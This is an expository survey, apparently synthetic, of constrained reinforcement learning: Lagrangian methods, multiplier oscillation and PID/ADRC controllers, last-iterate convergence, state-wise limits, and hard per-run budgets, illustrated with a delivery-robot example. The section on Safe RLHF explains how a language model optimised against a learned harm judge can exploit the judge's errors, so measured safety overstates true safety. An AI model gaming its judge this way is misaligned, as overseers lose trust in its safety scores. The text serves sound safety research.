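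When the limit makes randomisation necessary, a learning algorithm can find the optimal Lagrange multiplier and still return a policy that does not solve the constrained problem. Every solution of the constrained problem is a best reply to that multiplier. But once the multiplier is fixed, the problem has no limit, so it also has a deterministic best reply. If the constrained problem has only randomised solutions, this deterministic policy ties with them without being one of them, and the algorithm can return any of the tied policies. If the best reply is unique, it is the optimal policy of the constrained problem.

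With one limit and a positive Lagrange multiplier, a tie is easy to resolve once both policies are known. The designer mixes a best reply whose expected cost is above the limit $d$ with one whose expected cost is below it, so that the mixture's expected cost equals $d$. For the robot, this mixture is the fair coin. With several limits, many policies can tie, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that choosing among them is generally as hard as solving the original problem.

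Their remedy is to treat the multiplier $\lambda$ as part of the state. During training, the agent learns a policy $\pi(a\mid s,\lambda)$ that is a best reply to any value of $\lambda$ it might face. After deployment, $\lambda$ keeps changing according to the costs the agent actually incurs, so it tracks how far the agent has exceeded its limit, and the policy switches with it.

If the robot used this method and counted actual collisions, each collision would raise the multiplier by 0.99 times the step size, and each day without one would lower it by 0.01 times the step size. In the long run, there would be about fifty fast days and fifty slow days for every collision. The average risk would be right, but the robot would not follow the fair-coin policy on any day.

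Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that, with probability one, the long-run average cost of a single endless run satisfies every limit. They also proved that the gap between the expected reward and the best possible reward is at most proportional to the step size. Both results assume that some policy meets every limit with room to spare, that rewards are bounded, and that estimates of each policy's average reward are unbiased. The cost guarantee is stronger than one on expected cost because it covers almost every run, but it doesn't bound the cost over any finite stretch of a run.

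In another test of the method, an agent on a plane with four regions had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in them, respectively. All 100 test runs, each of 200,000 steps, met these requirements. In the problem with two sites, an ordinary primal-dual method reacted late. The first multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 training rounds, but the policy switched only about 8,000 rounds later, because it had to relearn its best reply. The shortfall kept growing in the meantime.

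### Averages and cancelled violations

The classic guarantees for primal-dual methods apply to a mixture of the policies from all the training rounds. The mixture's expected cost is the average over the rounds, so it converges when that average does. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that the designer has to store every policy, and that the policy drawn may break the limit badly. A robot owner who drew one of the 100 policies above would get "always fast", with a risk of 0.02, slightly more than half the time.

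In a small problem, the designer can avoid drawing a policy at random by averaging the occupancy measures and computing one randomised policy from the average. This shortcut isn't available for neural networks, because averaging two networks' weights does not average their behaviour. Practitioners therefore usually deploy the policy from the last round, which the guarantee does not cover.

An average can also hide what happens during training. Let $e_k=C(\pi_k)-d$ be the excess in round $k$. The usual measure, called weak regret, adds up the $e_k$ with their signs, so a cautious round cancels an unsafe one. Strong regret counts only the unsafe rounds:

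$$\text{weak}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}e_k,\qquad \text{strong}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\{0,e_k\}.$$

For the robot with a step size of 8,000, the weak regret is 0.04 after both 100 and 1,000 rounds. The strong regret rises from 0.52 to 5.02 over the same period, and it keeps growing at the same rate because every second round is unsafe. If the robot trains on real roads, the slow rounds do not undo the extra collisions in the fast ones.

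Methods based on the linear program can achieve a strong regret that grows only like $\sqrt K$, but they need a lot of computation in large problems. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* left open whether Lagrangian methods could also avoid cancellation. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a first answer with an algorithm whose strong regret also grows like $\sqrt K$. The algorithm starts by running a known strictly safe policy for a while to learn about the world, so the designer must have such a policy and know how much slack it leaves. Müller and colleagues consider this realistic for a racing car, for example, where a very slow policy that stays on the track would do. However, each round of their algorithm requires a lot of computation for planning.

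### Making the last policy converge

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, removed the cancellation from a primal-dual method by adding two terms to the Lagrangian:

$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda)=L(\pi,\lambda)+\tau\Big(\mathcal H(\pi)+\tfrac12\lambda^2\Big).$$

The entropy $\mathcal H(\pi)$ is larger the more evenly a policy spreads probability over its actions. It breaks the ties, because each price now has exactly one best reply, and this reply changes smoothly with the price. The robot's becomes

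$$p(\lambda)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(6-0.02\lambda)/\tau\big)} .$$

With only the entropy term, $\tau=1$ and the same step size of 8,000, the Lagrange multiplier now goes 0, 80, 158, 229, 278, 295, 299. By the seventh round the robot takes the fast route with probability 0.505, and it can stop there and deploy that policy. A smaller $\tau$ distorts the problem less but makes the policy respond more abruptly to changes in the multiplier. With $\tau=0.1$, the multiplier settles only if the step size is below about 2,000, so greater accuracy means slower learning.

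The second term pulls the multiplier $\lambda$ towards zero, which also damps the oscillation. However, the expected cost at the solution of the modified problem is $d+\tau\lambda$, slightly above the limit $d$. With $\lambda$ near 300, even $\tau=10^{-6}$ gives the robot a risk of 0.0103 instead of 0.01. The entropy term also affects safety, because it gives every action a positive probability, even dangerous ones.

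Müller and colleagues proved that if the algorithm can evaluate policies exactly, the policy in the last round comes within $\varepsilon$ of both the best reward and meeting the limits after a number of updates proportional to $1/\varepsilon^{10}$. This guarantee, called last-iterate convergence, holds for any number of limits as long as some policy is strictly safe. For an agent that has to learn the model as it goes, they proved a strong regret bound of order $K^{0.93}$. The share of rounds that exceed the limit by a given amount therefore tends to zero, but halving the bound on the average violation takes roughly 20,000 times as many rounds.

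Müller and colleagues' simulations were more encouraging. On random problems with five states, five actions and five steps, the unmodified method kept violating the limit, and changing its learning rate altered the frequency of the oscillations but not their size. The modified method settled down. They chose its settings by experiment because the theorem's settings would have needed far more rounds to show a benefit.

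*Augmented Lagrangians.* A different way to break the ties is to charge for the square of the excess as well. For a single limit, the method that Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, use maximises, apart from a constant,

$$R(\pi)-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\max\Big\{0,\;C(\pi)-d+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\Big\}^2 .$$

With a squared penalty, each further bit of risk adds a larger penalty than the last, so the best reply can be a mix. With $\beta=100{,}000$ and a multiplier of zero, the robot takes the fast route with probability 0.65. Their update rule halves the multiplier's distance to 300 each time, and the next probabilities are 0.575 and 0.5375. However, the penalty per unit of cost now depends on the current policy's total cost, so the first step of the loop is no longer an ordinary Markov decision process with a fixed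 reward. Its solution needs a separate analysis.

This method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$ gradient evaluations. The proof assumes that a run has a positive probability of starting in each state, and the bound gets worse as the smallest of these probabilities falls. A delivery robot that always starts from the same depot violates the assumption.

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, which the same group published in October 2026, drops that condition and requires only that a strictly safe policy exists. The algorithm uses the entropy term and regularises the multiplier, then solves the Lagrangian problem once more at the final multiplier. Because of the entropy term, this last step recovers a single policy from the multiplier. The algorithm needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ gradient evaluations if it solves the Lagrangian problem almost exactly in every round. With one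 policy update per round, it needs about $1/\varepsilon^5$, or $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ if it starts from a nearly exact solution for the first multiplier. With $n$ updates per round after such a start, the exponent is $2+3/2^n$, which is 2.375 for three updates.

These results assume exact gradients or small errors in them. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) covers an agent that has to explore an unknown world. Its method keeps the range of the Lagrange multipliers fixed, whereas Müller and colleagues let it grow with the required accuracy. This change cuts the number of runs needed in a small problem from about $1/\varepsilon^{14}$ to $1/\varepsilon^6$. The proof also covers some large problems in which the agent estimates values from features of the state. If the policy class cannot represent the ideal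 updates exactly, an error proportional to the cube root of the mismatch remains, so a mismatch of 0.001 contributes 0.1 times a constant.

The table compares the rates, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Last-iterate result | What it counts | Growth | Factor when $\varepsilon$ halves | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, exact evaluation | policy updates | $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ | 1,024 | strictly safe policy |
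| Lu and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | gradient evaluations | $1/\varepsilon^{6}$ | 64 | every state can start a run |
| Lu and colleagues, nearly exact best replies | gradient evaluations | $1/\varepsilon^{2}$ | 4 | strictly safe policy |
| Lu and colleagues, one update per round | gradient evaluations | $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ | 11 | strictly safe policy, accurate start |
| Tran and colleagues, unknown model | runs | $1/\varepsilon^{6}$ | 64 | strictly safe policy, exact policy updates |

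The robot's limit is 0.01, so an error of 0.001 is about the largest its owner could tolerate. At that accuracy, $1/\varepsilon^2$ is a million and $1/\varepsilon^6$ is $10^{18}$. The constants can also be large. For example, the bound of Tran and colleagues for linear models grows with the sixteenth power of the number of steps in a run. These are worst-case upper bounds, and the methods usually do much better in experiments. The theorems show that the last policy converges, but they help little in deciding when to stop training.

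All of these guarantees also allow the last policy to exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$. The designer can remove the excess by training with a slightly stricter limit. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, proved that a small margin is enough for zero violation with on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, compared with $1/\varepsilon^5$ in earlier work. Their guarantee covers an average over rounds and requires a simulator that can start from any state and action. The multiplier gives the reward lost per unit of tightening. With a multiplier of 300, tightening the robot's limit from 0.01 to 0.009 lowers its best reward by 0.3, from 7 to 6.7.

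A margin can also help during training. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) uses one that shrinks as the agent learns, and keeps the total violation nearly constant even when safe episodes are not allowed to offset unsafe ones. Some violations are unavoidable if the agent starts with no knowledge of what is safe because, as Müller and colleagues point out, it cannot find out that an action is unsafe without trying it at least once.

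## How well do Lagrangian-trained neural networks keep to their limits?

In most experiments the average cost settles near the limit, sometimes above it, and many individual runs exceed it. Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots. In the Safety Gym tasks (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), a robot earns reward for reaching goals and incurs a cost when it touches hazards, which often lie in its way. The robots range from a moving point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints, and each run lasts 1,000 steps. A later suite, Safety Gymnasium, includes robots that must run fast without breaking a speed limit.

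In an early and surprising result on Safety Gym, simple Lagrangian methods did as well as constrained policy optimisation (CPO) or better, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) recount in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The Lagrangian method reacts to violations, whereas CPO, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep every new policy within the limit, or nearly so. CPO uses a bound on how much expected reward and cost can differ between two similar policies, takes a small step, and projects the step back towards the permitted region. Each update requires a slow search. *SGPC* (2026) lists Lagrangian versions of standard learning algorithms, such as PPO-Lag and SAC-Lag.

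### Why the multiplier reacts late

A neural network changes its policy only a little in each round. Suppose the robot that cannot see the ice adjusts its probability $p$ of taking the fast route by a small multiple $a$ of the Lagrangian's slope, while the multiplier follows the usual rule with step size $\eta$. Treating rounds as continuous time,

$$\dot p=a\,(6-0.02\lambda),\qquad \dot\lambda=\eta\,(0.02p-0.01),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ddot p=-0.0004\,a\eta\,\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

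The last equation has the same form as the equation for a weight on a frictionless spring. Suppose $a=0.001$, $\eta=8{,}000$, and $p$ starts at 0.5 with a multiplier of zero. The risk starts exactly at the limit of 0.01, but a multiplier of zero doesn't penalise risk, so $p$ rises. The risk peaks at about 0.0121 when the multiplier reaches its correct value of 300. The multiplier keeps climbing because the risk is still above the limit, and it reaches 600 just as the risk gets back to 0.01. This is twice the correct value, so the risk keeps falling to about 0.0079 before it starts to rise again. The swings never die out, and each full cycle takes about 111 rounds.

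The multiplier lags because it is a running sum of past errors, an approach control engineers call integral control. Stooke and colleagues observed the same quarter-cycle lag between cost and multiplier when they trained a four-legged robot. Curvature in the reward and cost functions can damp the oscillation somewhat, but the delivery robot's functions are linear and provide no damping.

Their remedy is a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. With $e_k$ for the excess over the limit in round $k$ and $I_k$ for its running sum, which the algorithm never lets fall below zero, the multiplier becomes

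$$\lambda_k=\max\big\{0,\;K_P\,e_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\max(0,\,C(\pi_k)-C(\pi_{k-1}))\big\}.$$

The proportional term responds immediately to the current excess over the limit and is zero when the excess is zero. In the spring equation it adds friction of $0.0004\,a K_P\,\dot p$. With $K_P=280{,}000$, the delivery robot's risk overshoots once, to about 0.0108, and then settles at 0.01. The derivative term raises the multiplier whenever the risk is rising, even if it is still below the limit. The integral term is still needed because the other two are zero once the risk is steady at the limit, and the multiplier must remain above zero there.

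Stooke and colleagues tested this with PPO at limits between 25 and 200. In a task where the four-legged robot had to press buttons, the ordinary method's cost oscillated throughout training, and the proportional term damped the oscillation at all four limits tested. In another task, with a limit of 50 and four training runs per setting, they summed the cost above the limit over all rounds, without letting cautious rounds offset unsafe ones. The proportional term gave combinations of high reward and low total excess that no step size achieved without it. A very large step size also stopped the oscillation, but the multiplier jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

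### Does the damping carry over to other tasks?

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) are less encouraging about PID in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a EurIPS workshop paper. They trained PPO on four navigation tasks with a limit of 25 and ten random seeds (independent training runs from different random starts). To see what the best possible multiplier would achieve, they also trained policies with the multiplier fixed at many values. The best value varied from task to task with no visible pattern. The ordinary automatic update matched the best fixed multiplier on two tasks and beat it on the other two, which they attribute to learning proceeding very differently when the multiplier changes during training.

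PID could reduce the oscillations, but it needed careful tuning and did not consistently do better. Differences in controller gains may explain part of the disagreement with Stooke and colleagues, who mostly used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1. Spoor and colleagues used 0.0001, so a cost 100 above the limit would add only 0.01 to the multiplier. They acknowledge trying only one configuration. A controller that can fail because of one setting has a practical drawback, which the ordinary update shares. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation of the widely used toolkit OmniSafe, a large starting multiplier or learning rate can lead to low reward, and smaller values may lead to violations.

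An extended version of the study by Spoor and colleagues covers eight tasks, including four running robots. With a cost limit of 25, the two automatic multiplier updates ended training with mean costs between 16.8 and 29.8 on these robots. Three of the eight means, one for each update on each robot, were above the limit. The fixed multiplier was chosen from smoothed curves to hit the limit, but its mean costs were only 0.5 to 6.3, and it earned less reward than either automatic update on three of the four robots.

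Individual seeds also differ widely from these averages. On one robot, an automatic update averaged 22.3, with a spread of 15.1 either way. A designer who trains only once may well get a policy that exceeds the limit, even though the method's average is under it. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should therefore train with a stricter limit than the one they need. That would be the safety margin from the theory, but these experiments don't show how large to make it.

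### Estimating the drift

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different controller from engineering, called active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). An estimator uses recent costs to work out how the cost is drifting for reasons other than the multiplier, such as noise and the policy's own learning, and the update compensates for that drift. The controller also aims for a target that starts at the current cost and gradually falls to the limit. If the cost starts at 100 and is steady, the limit is 25 and the tightening rate is 0.1 per round, the target is about 80 after 10 rounds and 28 after 50. The gradual change avoids the large early corrections that cause overshoot. PID is a special case of the new rule.

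The tests covered twelve combinations of robot and task with five seeds, always with a limit of 25. The reported reductions are up to 74% in the share of runs over the limit, 89% in the size of the excess and 67% in average cost. The table gives results for PPO on six of the tasks. Each entry shows the share of runs during training whose cost exceeded 25, followed by the mean cost per run.

| Task | Ordinary update | PID | ADRC |
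|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 47%, 33.5 | 53%, 31.2 | 21%, 18.9 |
| Car, goal | 65%, 40.1 | 62%, 34.4 | 35%, 22.0 |
| Car, button | 90%, 84.1 | 85%, 69.0 | 50%, 34.2 |
| Racing car, goal | 81%, 54.2 | 72%, 49.0 | 47%, 30.1 |
| Racing car, push | 58%, 35.5 | 71%, 49.7 | 47%, 29.4 |
| Racing car, button | 97%, 90.5 | 97%, 103.2 | 81%, 59.1 |

ADRC did best in every row, but in four of the six rows its mean cost over training was still above the limit. The four tasks with a legged "ant" robot add little evidence, because on three of them every PPO version exceeded the limit in fewer than 1% of runs.

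Some of the improvement comes from extra caution. On a hopping robot trained with PPO, ADRC reduced the share of violating runs from PID's 40% to 17%, but mean reward also fell, from 1,366 to 1,156. With TRPO, a related learning algorithm, the share fell from 39% to 1% and the reward from 1,448 to 1,081. ADRC's mean cost with TRPO was 12.0, less than half of what the limit allowed. Comparing the methods at equal mean cost would be fairer. ADRC's results also depend on how quickly it tightens the limit. Across five tightening rates on one racing-car task, the share of violating runs ranged from 33% to 63%, compared with 79% for PID.

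### What a mean cost below the limit allows

These benchmarks limit the average cost, so a policy can pass them and still often exceed the limit in individual runs. After training on a swimming robot, PPO with PID had a mean cost of 22.4, within the limit of 25, but 28% of its runs were above 25. With ADRC, the mean was 16.8 and 14% of runs were above 25.

As the theory suggested, the final policy may exceed the limit even when the average cost over training is within it. Zhang and colleagues also trained the hopping robot with RCPO, an older Lagrangian method, using three seeds. The mean cost was 23.2 during training but 37.5 when they evaluated the trained policy, with a very wide spread. Two methods that don't use a Lagrangian also went from below the limit in training to above it in evaluation. Many papers report the average over the last 5% or 10% of training, which combines results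 from successive policies and can hide this problem.

The limits are loose if the aim is to prevent accidents. If every unsafe step costs 1, a limit of 25 lets the robot spend 2.5% of a 1,000-step run in violation. For most of the running robots, Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at limits of 5 and 400, and a limit of 400 would allow speeding in 40% of steps. Testing at several limits is useful because the same method can rank first at one and last at another. But the delivery robot could collide once on every run, at a cost of 1, and still be well within all of these limits. Its owner asked for a risk of 0.01 per run, and a change of 0.01 in a mean cost of 25 would be too small to distinguish from noise. Benchmarks of this kind measure how well a method controls frequent, mild violations. They seldom measure the probability of a rare catastrophe, because that takes far larger samples.

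### A price for every state

An average limit also allows high risk from some starting states if the risk from others is low enough. Imposing the limit separately in every state prevents this, but every state then needs its own multiplier. Suppose the delivery robot can see the ice. Under the average limit of 0.01, it can take the fast route on every dry day and half of the icy ones, for a mean reward of 9.4. The fast route has a risk of 0.1 on icy days, so if the limit applies to those days separately, the robot can take that route on only one icy day in ten, and the mean reward falls to 8.92. The multiplier is then 60 on icy days and zero on dry ones.

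With continuous states there are infinitely many multipliers, one for each state, so a second neural network has to produce them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why earlier attempts oscillated even more than a single multiplier. A network that raises the multiplier at one dangerous state also raises it at similar states, including safe ones. And when the policy stops visiting a hazard, further training can erase the penalty that kept it away.

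They add a squared penalty, which responds at once to a violation, and they change how the multiplier network learns. Instead of nudging its weights in the direction of the violation, they compute the value that each state's multiplier ought to have after the update,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s)=\max\{0,\;\lambda(s)+\rho\,F(s)\},$$

and train the network to match it. Here $F(s)$ is the expected discounted number of unsafe steps from state $s$, and $\rho$ is the weight of the squared penalty. When they went back to nudging the weights, training oscillated more.

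On eight Safety Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each, the method had the best overall balance of reward and cost. A single multiplier and the earlier multiplier network both oscillated strongly, while PID was steadier but often got less reward. The learned multipliers also plausibly reflect danger, since the region where they are high spreads out in front of the obstacles as the robot speeds up, consistent with its longer braking distance.

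The evidence for safety in every state is weaker. The learning curves show the mean cost per run, not whether the limit held from each state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also relaxed the strict limit of zero to 0.1, because the strict one could make policies too cautious. With their discount factor of 0.99, one unsafe step 230 steps ahead counts for slightly less than 0.1, so a start state can meet the relaxed limit even if the policy is certain to take that unsafe step. Their convergence proof assumes that the network can represent the multipliers exactly and that cost is a convex function of the policy. They do not prove that this convexity holds for neural networks.

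### When a learned judge sets the cost

A simulator can detect when a robot touches a hazard, but there is no equivalent signal for a harmful answer from a chatbot, so developers train a second model to provide one. In Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, people compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. One model is trained to predict the helpfulness judgements and provides the reward $R$. Another is trained on the harmlessness judgements and provides the cost $\hat C$, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. The language model is the policy, a prompt is the state and a whole answer is the action. Training then follows the usual Lagrangian loop, with a limit on the expected cost.

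Stepwise alignment solves a similar problem in two passes. Language-model training normally includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. For a fixed multiplier, the best policy is then

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}\;e^{-\lambda \hat C(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. Because the two exponentials multiply, a developer can train for helpfulness first and then adjust the result for safety. The penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$ also breaks ties, just as an entropy term does. In practice the developer still has to find the correct multiplier, and a network only approximates the formula.

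The limit applies to the mean score, which is a weaker safeguard here than for robots because negative scores can offset positive ones. If 99 answers score −1 and one scores +50, the mean is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. One remedy is to limit the average of the worst few per cent of scores instead. High-confidence versions of Safe RLHF address the error from testing on a finite sample. They train the model against a stricter limit, then test it on separate prompts and accept it only if an upper confidence bound on its mean score is within the real limit.

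Both guarantees concern the judge's scores. If $C$ is the true harm, then for the trained policy $\pi$

$$\mathbb E_\pi[C]=\mathbb E_\pi[\hat C]+\mathbb E_\pi[C-\hat C].$$

Training and testing control the first term on the right. The second is the judge's average error on the trained model's answers, which can differ from the answers on which developers checked the judge. Optimisation tends to make this error worse, because training penalises harmful answers too little when the judge underrates their harm. A limit on the worst scores doesn't help with a harmful answer that the judge rates as harmless, because that answer's score isn't among the worst.

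The delivery robot has the same problem if its collision detector misses one collision in three. The fast route then appears to have a risk of 0.0133, and the Lagrangian method converges to taking it three days in four. The measured risk is exactly 0.01, but the true risk is 0.015. More test runs would only confirm the measured figure. To bound the true risk, the owner needs a separate bound on the detector's error under the policy the robot actually follows.

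## What changes when the limit must hold on every run?

A hard limit applies to each run separately, so safe runs cannot offset an unsafe one. McMahan and Zhu call their version an anytime constraint, which requires that, with probability one, the accumulated cost stays within the budget $B$ at every step. If costs are never negative, checking the total at the end is enough.

When the state is visible, the best policy under an average limit may need to randomise but never needs memory. Requiring the limit to hold on every run removes the need to randomise, but the best policy may then need memory.

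### Why the policy has to keep count

Take the robot that makes ten trips per run and cannot see the ice, and suppose that its owner allows at most one collision per run, without exception. A robot that counts its collisions can take the fast route until the first one and the slow route from then on. A second collision is then impossible, and the expected reward is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{9}\big(4+6\cdot 0.98^{k}\big)=40+300\,(1-0.98^{10})\approx 94.9 .$$

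A robot that doesn't count its collisions can take the fast route on only one of the ten trips, because any chance of a second fast trip brings a chance of a second collision. It earns 46.

An agent that doesn't track its costs can lose an unlimited amount of reward, as McMahan and Zhu show with a two-step problem. At the first step, the agent incurs a cost of either $B$ or 0, each with probability one half, whatever it does. At the second, it can earn a reward $x$ at a further cost of $B$. If no run may cost more than $B$, an agent that remembers the first cost can take the reward half the time, but one that doesn't must always leave it and so loses $x/2$ on average, however large $x$ is. The best policy under an average limit of $B$ takes the reward on half of all runs regardless of the first cost, so a quarter of its runs cost $2B$. Adding a safety margin by tightening the average limit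 to $B/2$ would prevent this, but the policy would then earn nothing, so the agent still needs to track its costs.

However, a hard limit does not control how often the agent uses up its budget. The counting robot has a collision on 18% of its runs, while the average limit in the earlier ten-trip example allowed only 0.1 expected collisions.

### Why randomisation no longer helps

For any randomised policy that keeps to an anytime constraint, some deterministic policy also keeps to it and earns at least as much. McMahan and Zhu prove this by constructing the deterministic policy. After each history, it takes whichever of the randomised policy's possible actions has the highest immediate reward plus expected later reward.

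The new policy stays within the budget on every run, because each run it can produce was also possible under the old policy, and none of those exceeded the budget. The reward cannot fall either, since the best of several actions is at least as good as their weighted average. Working back from the last step to the first extends this comparison to the whole run.

The argument about cost fails under an average limit, because dropping some runs changes the average over those that remain. If the robot with the fair coin keeps only its more rewarding action, its risk doubles from 0.01 to 0.02. Under a hard limit, an owner who finds randomised policies hard to predict or justify can insist on a deterministic one without losing any reward.

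### Why the best policy is hard to compute

If the owner lowers the ten-trip budget from 1 collision to 0.99, no collision is allowed, and the best reward drops from 94.9 to 40. Under an average limit, the robot would lose only 3 units of reward for each 0.01 taken off the limit. McMahan and Zhu prove that such jumps are a general feature, because the best reward varies continuously with the rewards but not with the costs or the budget. The best reward is therefore not a concave function of the limit, and concavity was why the Lagrangian method had no duality gap. Small errors in measuring costs also matter more, since a slight overestimate can rule out the best option.

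The problem contains the knapsack problem as a special case, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Suppose the robot has 10 units of battery to spare and passes three optional deliveries, which use 6, 5 and 5 units and earn rewards of 9, 7 and 7. The best choice is to skip the first delivery and make the other two, for a reward of 14. Three deliveries are easy to check by hand, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional delivery, and the problem is NP-hard in general.

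The same choice is easy under an average limit. The robot ranks the deliveries by reward per unit of battery, accepts them in that order, and tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to make the one that would exceed the limit. It makes the 6-unit delivery every time and one of the others on 80% of runs, which earns 14.6 on average. Average consumption is exactly 10, but 80% of the runs use 11. A hard limit forbids those runs, and the derandomisation result means that no other way of randomising can avoid the difficulty.

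With two hard limits, even finding a policy that satisfies both is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu show this with an agent that receives a list of whole numbers one at a time and must charge each to one of two budgets, each equal to half the list's total. The agent can stay within both budgets only if the list splits into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether such a split exists is a classic NP-hard problem. Accepting a lower reward does not help, because finding any permissible policy is already hard.

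### Adding the accumulated cost to the state

The remedy is to put the accumulated cost $\bar c$ into the state and delete every action that could take it over the budget. What remains is an ordinary problem without a limit. When the cost of each action is known exactly, McMahan writes the solution as one recursion, which runs backwards from the last step:

$$V_h(s,\bar c)=\max_{a:\;\bar c+c_h(s,a)\le B}\Big[r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}\big(s',\,\bar c+c_h(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

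Here $V_h(s,\bar c)$ is the best expected reward from step $h$ onwards. If costs are random, an action stays available only if its largest possible cost fits within the remaining budget. The fast route can cost 0 or 1, so under a budget of 1 it is available only until the first collision. The robot's state only has to record the number of trips so far and whether a collision has happened.

Checking one step ahead is not always enough. Suppose the robot has 10 units of fuel and a customer lives 6 units away. The outward trip fits the budget, but the robot can't get back. The recursion handles such dead ends by giving a value of minus infinity to any situation with no available action. Working backwards, it also gives minus infinity to any action that might lead there, so the solution avoids that action. There are no dead ends if some action that uses none of the budget, such as the slow route,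 is always available. A shield is a component that removes dangerous actions in this way before the policy chooses. When the state is hidden, the shield has to work from the set of states that are still possible.

McMahan and Zhu keep the enlarged state space finite by building it forwards. They start from the initial state with a total cost of zero and add only the combinations of state and total cost that the agent could reach through available actions. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of distinct cost totals that can occur. This number is small if the costs are coarse. For example, a battery gauge that shows whole percentages has only 101 readings, however long the run. With arbitrary decimal costs, the number of totals can double at every step. In their tests on random knapsack problems, the exact method already took about a minute for 15 steps.

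The deletion rule depends only on which costs are possible, not on how likely they are. If the road is icy on 30% of days instead of 20%, the robot with the fair coin exceeds its average limit by half, while the counting robot still never has a second collision. The drawback is that a hard limit does not distinguish a danger of one in a billion from a danger of one in ten, and a budget of zero forbids both. The robot can meet that budget only because the model assigns the slow route a risk of exactly zero, which is not true of any real road.

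### What the approximations give up

Because the exact problem is NP-hard, a fast general method has to approximate. McMahan and Zhu let the cost slightly exceed the budget $B$. They round every cost down to a multiple of $\epsilon/H$, where $H$ is the number of steps, so the recorded total is never more than $\epsilon$ below the true one. For a battery of 100 units, 50 steps and $\epsilon=1$, the recorded total has about 5,000 possible values. The resulting policy earns at least the best permissible reward, and its cost never exceeds $B+\epsilon$.

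An owner who cannot accept any excess can run the same method with a budget of $B-\epsilon$. This keeps the policy within the true budget, but the reward only matches the best possible under the smaller budget, which can be far lower because the best reward can jump as the budget changes. On random knapsack problems with 10 to 50 steps, the two versions earned nearly the same reward, even in the worst of ten trials. The rounded method took about two seconds for 100 steps.

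In 2024, McMahan found a way to stay strictly within the budget by giving up a little reward instead. The method searches for the lowest-cost policy that earns at least a given expected reward. The state includes a demand $v$, the expected reward that the agent still has to earn, instead of the accumulated cost. The agent picks an action and sets a new demand for each possible next state. The immediate reward plus the average of the new demands, weighted by the probability of each next state, must be at least $v$.

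The algorithm rounds the demands but not the costs, so the rounding error can only reduce the reward. Choosing a demand for each possible next state is itself a knapsack problem. The algorithm solves it approximately by going through the next states one at a time and rounding the running total.

The same scheme finds near-optimal deterministic policies under an average limit, a problem that had been open for nearly 25 years. It handles only one limit and needs rewards that are bounded or non-negative. It also cannot recover the reward lost by not randomising. For the robot's single trip, it would return "always slow", with a reward of 4. Its running time is polynomial, but the bound grows with the seventh power of the number of steps and the fifth power of the number of states. For ten steps, 100 states, five actions, rewards up to 1 and an error of 0.1, the bound is about $5\times10^{20}$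 operations, ignoring a constant factor.

McMahan again relaxed the limits in 2025 to handle several limits of different kinds. This second scheme keeps the full reward and exceeds each limit by at most $\epsilon$. A limit of $\delta$ on the probability of a bad run becomes $\delta+\epsilon$. The robot's owner asked for a limit of 0.01, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 would double the permitted risk.

| Scheme | Limits it can handle | Budget | Reward |
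|---|---|---|---|
| McMahan and Zhu, rounded costs | a fixed number of hard limits | exceeded by at most $\epsilon$ | at least the optimum |
| McMahan and Zhu, smaller budget | a fixed number of hard limits | kept | at least the optimum for $B-\epsilon$ |
| McMahan, 2024 | one hard or average limit | kept | within $\epsilon$ of the optimum |
| McMahan, 2025 | a fixed number, of mixed kinds | exceeded by at most $\epsilon$ | at least the optimum |

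Mixed limits suit an owner who wants no more than 0.1 expected collisions in ten trips and never more than one actual collision. The robot can take the fast route on its first five trips, switching to the slow route for the rest of the run if it has a collision. If it has had none after five trips, it takes the fast route on the sixth with probability 0.22 and the slow route on the last four. It never has two collisions, and it earns 70, the same as the robot that tosses a fair coin before each trip, so the hard limit does not reduce its earnings in this case. Without randomising on the sixth trip, the robot would earn 68.8, so randomisation is useful again when the owner adds an average limit to the hard one.

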